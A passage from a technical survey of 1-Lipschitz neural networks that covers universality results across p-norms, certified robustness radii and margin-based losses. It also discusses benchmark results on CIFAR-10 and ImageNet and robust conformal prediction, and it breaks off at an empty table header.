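passes through every sample. At $x_k$, the functions $g_{kj}$ all equal $y_k$, so the minimum is at most $y_k$. For any other $i$, the maximum includes $g_{ik}(x_k) = y_k$, so the minimum is also at least $y_k$. Maxima and minima of 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz, so with enough samples $g$ is close to the original function everywhere. ReLU networks can compute maxima and minima, for instance as $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$.

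The network for $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, but its matrices may have norms well above one, so checking the norm of each layer would not verify that it is 1-Lipschitz. Computing the Lipschitz constant directly is NP-hard.

### Component-wise activations fail in the ∞-norm

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, studied networks whose matrices have absolute row sums of at most one and whose activations act on each coordinate separately. The activations may be any 1-Lipschitz functions. For every such network $f$ with $d \ge 2$ inputs, there is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ at which

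$$|f(x) - \max(x_1, \dots, x_d)| \ge \frac12 - \frac{1}{2d}.$$

The maximum is 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm, so these networks cannot approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in that norm, whatever their width and depth. Even the constant function $\tfrac12$ approximates the maximum with an error of at most $\tfrac12$.

The case of two inputs contains the whole argument. Compare the output at $(0,0)$ with the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In the first layer, a unit with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ changes by $|w_1|$ in one comparison and by $|w_2|$ in the other, so the two changes add up to at most one. The activation cannot enlarge either of them. A unit in the next layer combines such units with weights whose absolute values sum to at most one, so its two changes also add up to at most one. Continuing to the output gives

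$$|f(1,0) - f(0,0)| + |f(0,1) - f(0,0)| \le 1.$$

The maximum changes by 1 in each of the two comparisons, for a total of 2. If $f$ is within $e$ of the maximum at all three points, each of its changes is at least $1 - 2e$. Therefore $2(1 - 2e) \le 1$, so $e \ge \tfrac14$. With $d$ inputs there are $d$ comparisons, and $d(1 - 2e) \le 1$ gives the theorem's bound.

The bound is also exact. On the unit square, the affine function $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + \tfrac14$ is always within $\tfrac14$ of the maximum. With $d$ inputs, the average plus $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$ has a worst-case error of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$, which equals the theorem's lower bound. No constrained network of this kind, however large, therefore approximates the maximum better than the average plus a constant. The same holds for the minimum and every other order statistic (the $k$-th largest input).

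For inputs that are 0 or 1, the maximum is the logical OR and the minimum is the logical AND. To compute OR exactly, a network's output must rise from 0 to 1 when any single input does, but a row sum of one forces the network to divide its weight among the inputs. Zhang and colleagues consider a dataset made up of the zero vector and the $d$ vectors with a single entry of 1 and the rest 0, labelled by OR. Any two of these points are at distance one in the ∞-norm, so a nearest-neighbour classifier tolerates every perturbation smaller than $\tfrac12$. They show that a constrained network with component-wise activations can guarantee a tolerance of at most $\tfrac{1}{2d}$, which is about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. They suspect that this contributes to the poor results of such networks on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

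The theorem also shows that preserving slope is not enough. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere, but it is component-wise, so the theorem applies to it.

ReLU does worse still and fails even with one input. Neumayer and colleagues use a 2018 theorem by Huster, Chiang and Chadha. Along a straight line through the origin, followed at unit speed in the ∞-norm, the absolute changes in slope of a ReLU network with bounded row sums add up to at most 2, at any depth. The triangular hat function changes slope by 1, 2 and 1, a total of 4. A limit of functions cannot have a larger total than all the functions that approach it, so the networks cannot get arbitrarily close to the hat. Splines are not subject to this particular bound. Applying $|x| - \tfrac12$, then $|x| - \tfrac14$, and so on for $m$ steps produces a sawtooth with $2^m$ pieces, all of slope 1 or −1, and a total slope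 change of $2(2^m - 1)$.

### Why GroupSort succeeds in the ∞-norm

The formula $\min_i \max_j g_{ij}$ uses only affine functions, maxima and minima. A family of networks is therefore universal if it contains the 1-Lipschitz affine functions and is a lattice, meaning that it contains $\max(f, g)$ and $\min(f, g)$ whenever it contains $f$ and $g$. Anil and colleagues prove a more general criterion, a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for 1-Lipschitz functions, which requires only that the lattice contain a function through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function can pass through.

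They apply it to MaxMin networks with the limits

$$\|W_1\|_{p \to \infty} \le 1, \qquad \|W_k\|_\infty \le 1 \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, K.$$

These networks can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the p-norm, for any $p$ from 1 to ∞. One layer computes the affine ones. A larger network can compute the maximum or minimum of two networks $f$ and $g$ with the same number of layers. Its first weight matrix is that of $f$ stacked on top of that of $g$, so that both receive the same input. Each later matrix contains the corresponding matrices of $f$ and $g$ as separate blocks, with zeros elsewhere. These layers output the pair $(f(x), g(x))$. MaxMin sorts the pair, and one more matrix selects the larger or the smaller value.

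The stacked matrix still satisfies both limits, because they apply to each row separately and stacking adds rows without increasing the norm of any row. For the ∞-norm, stacking also extends the theorem to functions with several outputs, since we can approximate each output with its own network and stack the networks.

Under the spectral norm, the stacked matrix can have norm greater than 1. If both networks start with the identity matrix, the stacked layer sends $x$ to $(x, x)$, which is $\sqrt2$ times as long as $x$. Dividing the layer by $\sqrt2$ brings its norm back to 1, but the combined network then computes $\max(f, g)/\sqrt2$. Copying the input $n$ times requires dividing by $\sqrt n$, or by $n^{1/p}$ in a general p-norm. This factor is 1 only for $p = \infty$. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues found no 1-Lipschitz function that spectral-norm-constrained GroupSort networks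 failed to approximate, but they could not prove universality.

The universality of MaxMin in the ∞-norm depends on depth. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with $M \le \log_2 d$ layers misses every order statistic of $d$ inputs by at least

$$\frac12 - \frac{2^{M-2}}{d} \ge \frac14$$

somewhere in the unit cube, however wide it is. With 1,024 inputs, ten layers are too few. MaxMin compares two values at a time, so finding the largest of many values takes a knockout tournament with about $\log_2 d$ rounds, and a depth of this order is also enough.

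Norm-constrained MaxMin networks need depth proportional to $d$ to represent every logical function of $d$ inputs. The proof reduces each network that represents a logical function to a circuit of two-input logic gates. A circuit with one output and $M$ layers has fewer than $2^{M+1}$ gates, while most logical functions of $d$ variables need on the order of $2^d/d$ gates.

Two layers of ℓ∞-distance units can also represent every order statistic on a bounded region and every logical function. Each unit computes $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$, the distance from the input to a learned point $w$ plus a bias $b$. If every entry of $w$ is $-c$ for a large enough number $c$, and $b = -c$, the unit returns exactly the maximum of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues combine sorting with distance units in a network called SortNet.

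### Partial answers for the spectral norm

Before November 2026, the main result on component-wise activations was Neumayer and colleagues' proof that, for every $p$, networks with three-piece splines can approximate everything that p-norm-constrained networks with any other component-wise 1-Lipschitz activation can approximate. A piecewise-linear function can approximate any such activation arbitrarily well on a bounded range. Neumayer and colleagues show that every 1-Lipschitz piecewise-linear function of one variable is a composition of 1-Lipschitz functions with at most three pieces each. A network can implement this composition with identity matrices between the functions, since these matrices have norm one for every $p$.

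This makes splines the best component-wise choice but doesn't show that spline networks are universal. For networks with one input and one output, the chain proves universality, since it needs only one unit per layer. Neumayer and colleagues left open whether universality holds for more inputs, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues soon showed that it does not for $p = \infty$.

Murari and colleagues avoided the copying problem for residual ReLU networks built from the downhill steps described earlier. One such step can sort two coordinates, which gives their maximum and minimum. Their first theorem establishes universality for single-output functions in the 2-norm. It does not limit the norm of the matrix that feeds the input into the hidden layers, and instead requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz. The theorem does not cover practical versions, which limit that matrix to norm one.

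Their second theorem puts an explicit limit on every matrix and needs only $d + 3$ hidden units for $d$ inputs. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers, along with three working values. It computes the affine pieces one at a time from the stored input and keeps a running minimum and maximum. The matrices between the residual layers may have a spectral norm above one. The Lipschitz guarantee still holds because the proof measures a hidden vector by the largest of four numbers: the absolute values of the three working values and the Euclidean length of the stored input. In this mixed norm, as in the ∞-norm, reading the same value twice does not increase the norm.

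Both theorems concern functions with a single output. Murari and colleagues extended the approximation result to several outputs, but the resulting family also contains networks that are not 1-Lipschitz. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown.

### Plain ReLU is enough in the spectral norm

A month later, Goujon (2026) settled the question in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proving that ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most one can approximate every 1-Lipschitz map from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$ on every bounded region, for all $d$ and $m$, with Euclidean distance on both inputs and outputs. Goujon wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and reports that a large language model assisted with the construction, the Lean proof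 and the first draft.

The absolute value shows how this is possible. Put the number $x$ into the plane as the point $(x, 0)$. Now choose a line through the origin that makes a small angle $\theta$ with the positive half of the axis. Leave the points on one side of the line where they are, and move each point on the other side to the nearest point on the line. If the negative half of the axis lies on the side that stays put, this step turns the positive half by $\theta$ and shortens it by a factor of $\cos\theta$. After $n$ such steps with $\theta = \pi/n$, the positive half lies on top of the negative half. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate gives

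$$f(x) = \begin{cases} -x & \text{if } x \le 0, \\ \cos(\pi/n)^n \, x & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

The slope on the right is 0.61 for $n = 10$, 0.95 for $n = 100$ and 0.995 for $n = 1{,}000$.

Every step is a constrained ReLU layer between two rotations. The first rotation turns the line onto a coordinate axis. The activation then replaces the coordinate $t$ perpendicular to the line with $\min(t, 0) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, and the second rotation turns the plane back. The other coordinate stays unchanged because a large bias makes it positive before the ReLU and the next layer subtracts that bias.

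No network in this sequence computes $|x|$ exactly. Each has full slope only on the negative side, as the theorem on affine pieces with full slope requires. But the slope on the positive side approaches full slope as the depth grows, so the theorem is compatible with the approximation result.

Goujon's general construction uses the same ingredients:

1. Choose finitely many sample points $x_i$ so close together that every point of the region is within $\varepsilon/3$ of one of them, and let $y_i = f(x_i)$. It is enough for the network to bring each $x_i$ to within $\varepsilon/3$ of $y_i$. Between the samples, the network and $f$ are both 1-Lipschitz, so each can drift by at most another $\varepsilon/3$.
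2. Work in $d + m$ dimensions. Start with the points $(x_i, 0)$ and move them in $J$ small steps to $(0, y_i)$. After $k$ steps, with $\theta = \pi/(2J)$, sample $i$ is at
$$(\cos\theta)^k \left(\cos(k\theta)\, x_i,\; \sin(k\theta)\, y_i\right).$$
3. Carry out each step with a proximal map. For a convex function $\varphi$, this map sends $v$ to the point $u$ that minimises $\varphi(u) + \tfrac12\|u - v\|_2^2$. Here $\varphi$ is the maximum of finitely many affine functions, one for each sample.
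4. Approximate each proximal map by projections onto halfspaces, the higher-dimensional version of the step that folds the line.

The small steps are necessary because proximal maps are more restricted than 1-Lipschitz maps. If two points differ by $\Delta$ before the map and by $\Delta'$ after it, then $\|\Delta'\|_2^2 \le \Delta^{\top}\Delta'$. A direct move from $(x_i, 0)$ to $(0, y_i)$ makes $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ perpendicular, so the right-hand side is zero and all the points would have to merge. A turn by a small angle $\theta$ is possible if the points are also scaled by $\cos\theta$. Together, the $J$ steps scale the points by $\cos(\pi/(2J))^J$, which is 0.88 for ten steps and 0.988 for a hundred.

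Goujon gets from halfspaces to a proximal map by adding one dimension and considering the region above the graph of a flattened copy of $\varphi$. This region is an intersection of halfspaces, and for a suitable starting height, its nearest point lies almost directly above the proximal map's output. Projecting onto the halfspaces in turn leads to a point in the region, but not necessarily the nearest one. The network therefore averages the result of each round of projections with the starting point before beginning the next, an old technique from fixed-point theory.

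The lattice proof fails in the spectral norm because it computes maxima by stacking two networks, which requires two copies of the input. Averaging also needs two copies, but a constrained network can compute $\alpha N_1(x) + (1 - \alpha)N_2(x)$ exactly. It first maps $x$ to $(\sqrt{\alpha}\,x, \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\,x)$, which has the same Euclidean length as $x$. It then applies rescaled versions of $N_1$ and $N_2$ to the two parts and adds the results with weights $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $\sqrt{1 - \alpha}$.

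The theorem also answers the question Anil and colleagues left open. MaxMin can reproduce ReLU, so GroupSort networks with spectral-norm limits are universal too, as are networks with spline, absolute value or Householder activations. If network size is unlimited, the choice among these activations doesn't affect which functions such networks can approximate.

The choice still matters at any realistic network size, as the Wasserstein tests showed. Goujon's proof puts no bound on width or depth. Each small step in the proof involves a halfspace for each sample and many rounds of projections, and the number of samples needed to cover a cube grows exponentially with its dimension. The theorem also does not address training.

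### The 1-norm and the other exponents

Goujon's construction depends on rotations, which preserve lengths only in the 2-norm. A 45-degree rotation has norm $2^{|1/p - 1/2|}$ in the p-norm, which exceeds one unless $p = 2$. A short argument shows that no other construction can replace it in those norms for component-wise activations.

Take several pairs of inputs. For each unit, collect the changes in its value across these pairs in a vector $\Delta$. If every matrix satisfies $\|W_k\|_p \le 1$ for a finite $p$ and the activations are component-wise and 1-Lipschitz, then

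$$\sum_{\text{outputs } i} \|\Delta_i\|_2^p \;\le\; \sum_{\text{inputs } j} \|\Delta_j\|_2^p.$$

The activations can only shrink the entries of these vectors. For a weight matrix, let $g$ be a vector of independent standard normal variables. The matrix maps the values $g^{\top}\Delta_j$ before the layer to those after it, so the sum of $|g^{\top}\Delta_j|^p$ over $j$ cannot grow. Each $g^{\top}\Delta_j$ is normal with standard deviation $\|\Delta_j\|_2$, so the average of $|g^{\top}\Delta_j|^p$ is $\|\Delta_j\|_2^p$ times a constant that depends only on $p$. Averaging over $g$ then gives the inequality.

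For $p > 2$, this inequality excludes the maximum of two inputs. When $(0,0)$ is compared with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first input has $\Delta = (1,0)$ and the second has $\Delta = (0,1)$, so the right-hand side is 2. The maximum has $\Delta = (1,1)$, so the left-hand side is $2^{p/2}$, which is more than 2. For $p = 4$, the error in approximating the maximum on the unit square is at least 0.08.

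For $p < 2$, consider the map from $x$ to $(\min(x, 0), \max(x, 0))$, which sends the line to an L-shaped path and is 1-Lipschitz for every $p$. Compare $x = 0$ with $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The input has $\Delta = (-1, 1)$, so the right-hand side is $2^{p/2}$. The two outputs have $\Delta = (-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the left-hand side is 2, which is larger. Both conflicts disappear at $p = 2$, where the two sides are equal, as Goujon's theorem requires. MaxMin computes both functions exactly in every p-norm, the second by sorting the pair $(x, 0)$.

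For $p < 2$ and a single output, this inequality rules out nothing. With $p = 1$, however, ReLU networks cannot approximate even $|x|$ arbitrarily well. For each unit, let $s$ and $t$ be the changes in its value when $x$ moves from 0 to −1 and from 0 to 1, and let $m$ be the largest of $|s|$, $|t|$ and $|s + t|$. ReLU can shrink $s$ and $t` but cannot enlarge them or change their signs, so it cannot increase $m$. Multiplying by a matrix whose columns have absolute sums of at most one cannot increase the total of $m$ over all units. The input has $s = -1$ and $t = 1$, so $m = 1$, but for $|x|$ both changes are 1 and $m = 2$. A ReLU network with column-sum limits therefore differs from $|x|$ by at least $\tfrac14$ somewhere between −1 and 1. The function $|x|/2 + \tfrac14$ achieves this error.

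Constraining the 1-norm of the weight matrices is less restrictive when the activation is the absolute value. The maximum of any two 1-Lipschitz affine functions $f$ and $g$ is $(f + g)/2 + |f - g|/2$, and the matrix that computes $(f + g)/2$ and $(f - g)/2$ has column sums of at most one. It is an open question whether this extends to all single-output functions.

The table assumes the same norm in every layer.

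| Norm | Component-wise activations | GroupSort |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | not universal with two or more outputs; with one output, ReLU fails and splines are open | open |
| 1 < p < 2 | not universal with two or more outputs; open with one | open |
| p = 2 | universal, even with ReLU | universal |
| 2 < p < ∞ | not universal with two or more inputs | open |
| p = ∞ | not universal with two or more inputs | universal |

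The open cases matter less than their number suggests, because a designer who needs one output and a guarantee in some other p-norm can use GroupSort with the mixed weight limits of Anil and colleagues, which are universal for every $p$. LHCb's lepton networks already use these limits for $p = 1$. With several outputs, all measured in the same p-norm, only $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$ have a proven universal design.

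### How large the networks have to be

Universality theorems do not give the rate at which the error falls as a network grows. Existing rates apply to networks whose product of norms is at most some limit $K$, which may exceed one. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, bound the error from above and below for smooth functions, using a product of ∞-norms that includes the biases. They extend the 2023 ReLU results of Jiao, Wang and Yang to a wide range of other activations. In the earlier ReLU construction, $K$ has to grow as the error falls. For functions with one degree of smoothness and $d$ inputs, halving the error multiplies $K$ by about $2^{d+1}$.

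Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, keep the limit on the product of norms fixed by using a split norm instead of the spectral norm. In $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the two units are never active together, but the product of spectral norms counts both and equals 2. The split norm of a matrix is the largest spectral norm among the parts of it that correspond to sets of units without such opposite pairs. The product of split norms for this network is 1, which is its exact Lipschitz constant. In general, the product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

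With a fixed width and a fixed bound on this product, ReLU networks with a depth of order $D \log D$ can approximate a function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$ (roughly the number of bounded derivatives) to within a constant multiple of $D^{-s/d}$. Apart from the logarithm, the error falls with the number of parameters at a standard rate for networks without a norm limit. The theorem requires $s > d/2 + 1$. A function of ten inputs therefore needs more than six derivatives, so the theorem does not cover $|x|$, the maximum or most other functions with corners.

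The fixed bound, which depends on $d$ and $s$, is also far larger than one. For two inputs, one of the constants in Shi and colleagues' proof already exceeds $e^{10^{12}}$. Dividing the network's output by such a large number would make the network 1-Lipschitz but also practically constant. When every spectral norm must be at most one, Goujon's theorem shows that networks that approximate well exist, but no comparable approximation rate is known.

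## Turning the constraint into a robustness guarantee and checking it

A norm-constrained classifier is 1-Lipschitz even if it approximates the ideal function poorly. Its scores on any input therefore give a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the decision cannot change. This radius is proportional to the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, so training has to produce large margins as well as correct predictions. The radius also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the network as implemented, which can exceed one because of iterations stopped before convergence, software bugs or rounding.

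### From margin to certified radius

Suppose that the scores $y$ are $K$-Lipschitz in the p-norm, that class $t$ has the highest score at $x$, and that $i$ is any other class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by some vector $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_p \le K\|\delta\|_p$. The gap $y_t - y_i$ changes by $\Delta_t - \Delta_i$, which is the dot product of $\Delta$ with a vector that has 1 in position $t$, −1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The p\*-norm of that vector is $2^{1/p^{\ast}}$, so Hölder's inequality gives

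$$|\Delta_t - \Delta_i| \le 2^{1/p^{\ast}} K \, \|\delta\|_p.$$

The decision cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than the margin. Since $1/p^{\ast} = 1 - 1/p$, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{2^{1/p^{\ast}} K} = \frac{2^{1/p}}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{margin}}{K}.$$

With a margin of 0.2 and $K = 1$, the radius is 0.2 for $p = 1$, 0.141 for $p = 2$ and 0.1 for $p = \infty$. The radius is largest for $p = 1$ because the combined change in the two competing scores is at most $\|\delta\|_1$, whereas in the ∞-norm one score can fall by $\|\delta\|_\infty$ while the other rises by the same amount.

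Brau et al. and Zhang et al. state this formula, but Anil et al. print a different condition for the ∞-norm. They require a margin above $K\varepsilon/2$ for protection against perturbations smaller than $\varepsilon$, while the derivation gives $2K\varepsilon$. The identity map from two inputs to two scores, which has $K = 1$, is a counterexample to the printed condition. Its margin at the input $(0.6, 0.4)$ is 0.2, which by that condition would protect against every perturbation smaller than 0.4. But adding $(-0.15, 0.15)$ gives $(0.45, 0.55)$ and reverses the decision. For their curve of guaranteed accuracy, Anil et al. describe a threshold of $K\varepsilon$, which would still make the radii twice as large as they should be.

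With the mixed weight limits and the ∞-norm on the scores, the radius is $\text{margin}/(2K)$ for every input norm. A two-class network with a single score $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class, has radius $|f(x)|/K$.

We can often certify a larger Euclidean radius by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the gap between scores $t$ and $i$ directly. This gap is a single-output function whose last weight vector is the difference between rows $t$ and $i$ of the last matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the length of that difference times the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers. If the two rows are $(0.6, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, -0.3)$, their difference has length 0.6 instead of the worst case, $\sqrt2$. A margin of 0.2 then certifies a radius of 0.33 instead of 0.141. If the last layer has orthonormal rows, every difference has length exactly $\sqrt2$, so the radius stays the same.

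A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a much smaller margin on the same image but certifies a radius of about 0.24.

The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. For a single score, the two are equal if the score falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the nearest boundary point. If the score falls more slowly on any part of that path, the radius is smaller than the distance. A wrong answer can also have a large radius, because the certificate shows only that the decision is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network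 classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen $\varepsilon$.

### Losses that reward margin

If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart, their radii cannot add up to more than $D$, since otherwise some point between them would have to belong to both classes. A larger margin for one image can therefore limit the margin of another, and the training loss determines which images get larger margins. A loss that stops penalizing an image once it is classified correctly leaves many images with radii close to zero.

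The multi-class hinge loss asks for a fixed margin $\kappa$:

$$\sum_{i \ne t} \max\left(0,\; \kappa - (y_t - y_i)\right),$$

where $t$ is now the true class. Once an image has margin $\kappa$, it contributes nothing more. To aim for Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$, one sets $\kappa = \sqrt2 K\varepsilon$.

A common alternative is cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature. It subtracts an offset $m$ from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature $\tau$, applies ordinary cross-entropy, and multiplies the result by $\tau$. With two classes and margin $M$ for the true class, this is

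$$\tau \log\left(1 + e^{(m - M)/\tau}\right).$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge $\max(0, m - M)$. At a high temperature, images whose margins are already well beyond the offset still affect the weights. Consider one image exactly at the offset and another 0.5 beyond it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is about 1% as large for the second image as for the first at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 75% as large at $\tau = 1$. A higher temperature thus uses more of the network's slope to enlarge the margins of easy images and less to classify hard images correctly. Consistent with this, Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures help at large radii but lower ordinary accuracy.

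Doubling every score doubles both the margin and $K$, so the radius stays the same. The choice of $K$ still affects the classifier because, under plain cross-entropy, doubling $K$ has the same effect as halving the temperature.

Other losses allocate margin more selectively. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". This class's score is the strongest competitor's score plus $\sqrt2 K\varepsilon$, so it is the highest exactly when the margin is too small for radius $\varepsilon$. Training with ordinary cross-entropy then rewards certified answers directly. EMMA adjusts the offset for each competing class, so that training enforces a large margin mainly against the classes that come close. The logit-annealing loss of BRONet gives less weight to images that are already well past the target.

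### Certified accuracy in the Euclidean norm

Researchers usually report CIFAR-10 results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The smallest radius, about 0.141, allows a change of 36 brightness steps in a single value, or less than one step per value if the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values in the image.

Hu and colleagues published LipNeXt in January 2026, and it has the highest certified accuracy in all but a few of their comparisons. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results alongside those of three earlier designs. AOL in the table is the network of almost-orthogonal layers.

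| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
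| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, AOL still leads at the largest radius, although it is ten points less accurate than the smaller LipNeXt on unperturbed images. The larger LipNeXt does better than the smaller one at 36/255 but worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall as they enlarged the network further, which they attribute to overfitting. The last row therefore adds images from a diffusion model to the training data. Such data help, but with diminishing returns, and Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

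ImageNet, with a thousand classes of larger photographs, is much harder. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% with generated images. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point above the best earlier result, though it used no generated images.

At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for this radius, and for each network they set the largest radius in the loss to 1.5 times the test radius. With the same architecture, training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. Even a radius of 1 is small for photographs. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by about two thirds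 of a brightness step.

Hu and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth on 400 of the ImageNet classes. At a depth of 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

The main rival for Euclidean perturbations is randomized smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). This method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues point out that it relies on a Lipschitz bound too. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes and $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, each transformed share $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz.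 The gap between them is therefore $2/\sigma$-Lipschitz, and the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it has to estimate the shares by sampling, so its certificates hold only with high probability. Hu and colleagues estimate that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, compared with one for a Lipschitz network.

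### Certificates in the ∞-norm

Anil and colleagues tested the ∞-norm on MNIST with row-sum limits, $K = 1{,}000$ and a hinge loss with margin $\kappa = Ka$, where $a$ was 0.1 or 0.3. By the corrected formula, an image that reaches this margin has a certified radius of $a/2$ (0.05 or 0.15). If $K$ multiplies the final scores, setting it to 1,000 only makes the loss and its gradients 1,000 times larger, because the hinge loss otherwise depends on the ratio $\kappa/K$, which equals $a$.

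MaxMin networks were more accurate than ReLU networks on clean images, had larger margins, and kept more accuracy under gradient-based attacks of up to 200 steps. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, could not match them at large perturbations in a network of this size, though Anil and colleagues expected a larger convolutional network to do better. Zhang and colleagues considered GroupSort's certified results in the ∞-norm much worse than those of methods that bound each layer's outputs in an ordinary network, even on MNIST.

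Component-wise activations do even worse, because the theorem limits their ∞-norm radius to $1/(2d)$ on some simple data sets with $d$-dimensional inputs. The most successful networks for this norm replace the constrained matrix product. One replacement is the ℓ∞-distance unit, $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$, which is 1-Lipschitz for every $w$ by the triangle inequality and so needs no limit on row sums.

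SortNet generalises this unit. It sorts the absolute differences $|x_j - w_j|$ from largest to smallest and sums them with weights $1-\rho$, $(1-\rho)\rho$, $(1-\rho)\rho^2$ and so on, where $0 \le \rho < 1$. With $\rho = 0$ only the largest difference counts, which gives the ℓ∞-distance unit. With $\rho = \tfrac12$, the differences 5, 3 and 1 give $2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375$. Sorting cannot increase the ∞-norm distance between two vectors, and the weights add up to at most one, so this unit is also 1-Lipschitz.

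Sorting separately for every unit would make training slow, so Zhang and colleagues use a random estimate that is right on average and needs only a maximum. They keep each difference independently with probability $1 - \rho$ and return the largest one kept, or zero if none remains. This returns the $i$-th largest difference exactly when it is kept and all the larger ones are dropped, which has probability $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$, the required weight.

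Zhang and colleagues report better certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on several data sets. On a reduced version of ImageNet, SortNet beat the best previous result of any kind with 22 times less training time. Researchers still use SortNet as a baseline in 2026. Randomized smoothing can also give ∞-norm certificates by dividing a Euclidean radius by $\sqrt d$, but this makes them small for large images.

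### Prediction sets that survive an attack

A Lipschitz bound can also protect a classifier that returns a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction chooses this set so that it contains the true label with a stated probability, say 90%. It needs a score $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly label $y$ fits input $x$. One computes this score for the true label of each of $n$ held-out calibration examples and takes a high quantile $q$ of these scores. For $n = 99$ and a 90% guarantee, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every label with a score of at most $q$.

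The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, which an attacker can prevent. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use the Lipschitz constant to restore it. If $s$ is $L$-Lipschitz in $x$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the true label's score by at most $L\varepsilon$. It is therefore enough to include every label with

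$$s(x, y) \le q + L\varepsilon.$$

If the ordinary set for the clean input contains the true label, this larger set for the attacked input also contains it. With $q = 0.6$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold rises to 0.7. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the 90% coverage is an average over inputs, so coverage may be lower for some kinds of input.

The same bound can measure how much protection an ordinary prediction set already has. If an example's true label satisfies $s(x, y) + L\varepsilon \le q$, no attack of size $\varepsilon$ can remove that label from the set. The share of such examples in a second held-out set, corrected for sampling error, is therefore a lower bound on the coverage under attack. Massena and colleagues prove such a bound for all $\varepsilon$ at once. They use fresh data because they found that an earlier proof had reused its calibration data in a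 way that invalidated the guarantee.

Massena and colleagues tested the method on four image data sets, including ImageNet. They report that it produces smaller robust prediction sets than earlier methods and adds almost no computation to ordinary conformal prediction. Methods based on smoothing need many noisy copies of each input, and those based on formal verification scale poorly to large networks.

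### What to check after training

All these guarantees assume a value of $K$, so the first check is to recompute the norm of every layer. For the spectral norm, this takes more power iterations than training uses.

Small underestimates of the norm multiply across layers. Dividing the example matrix by the first power-iteration estimate, 3.162, leaves a norm of 1.030, and 50 such layers have a product bound of 4.35.

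| Divisor | Norm left in each layer | Product bound for 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
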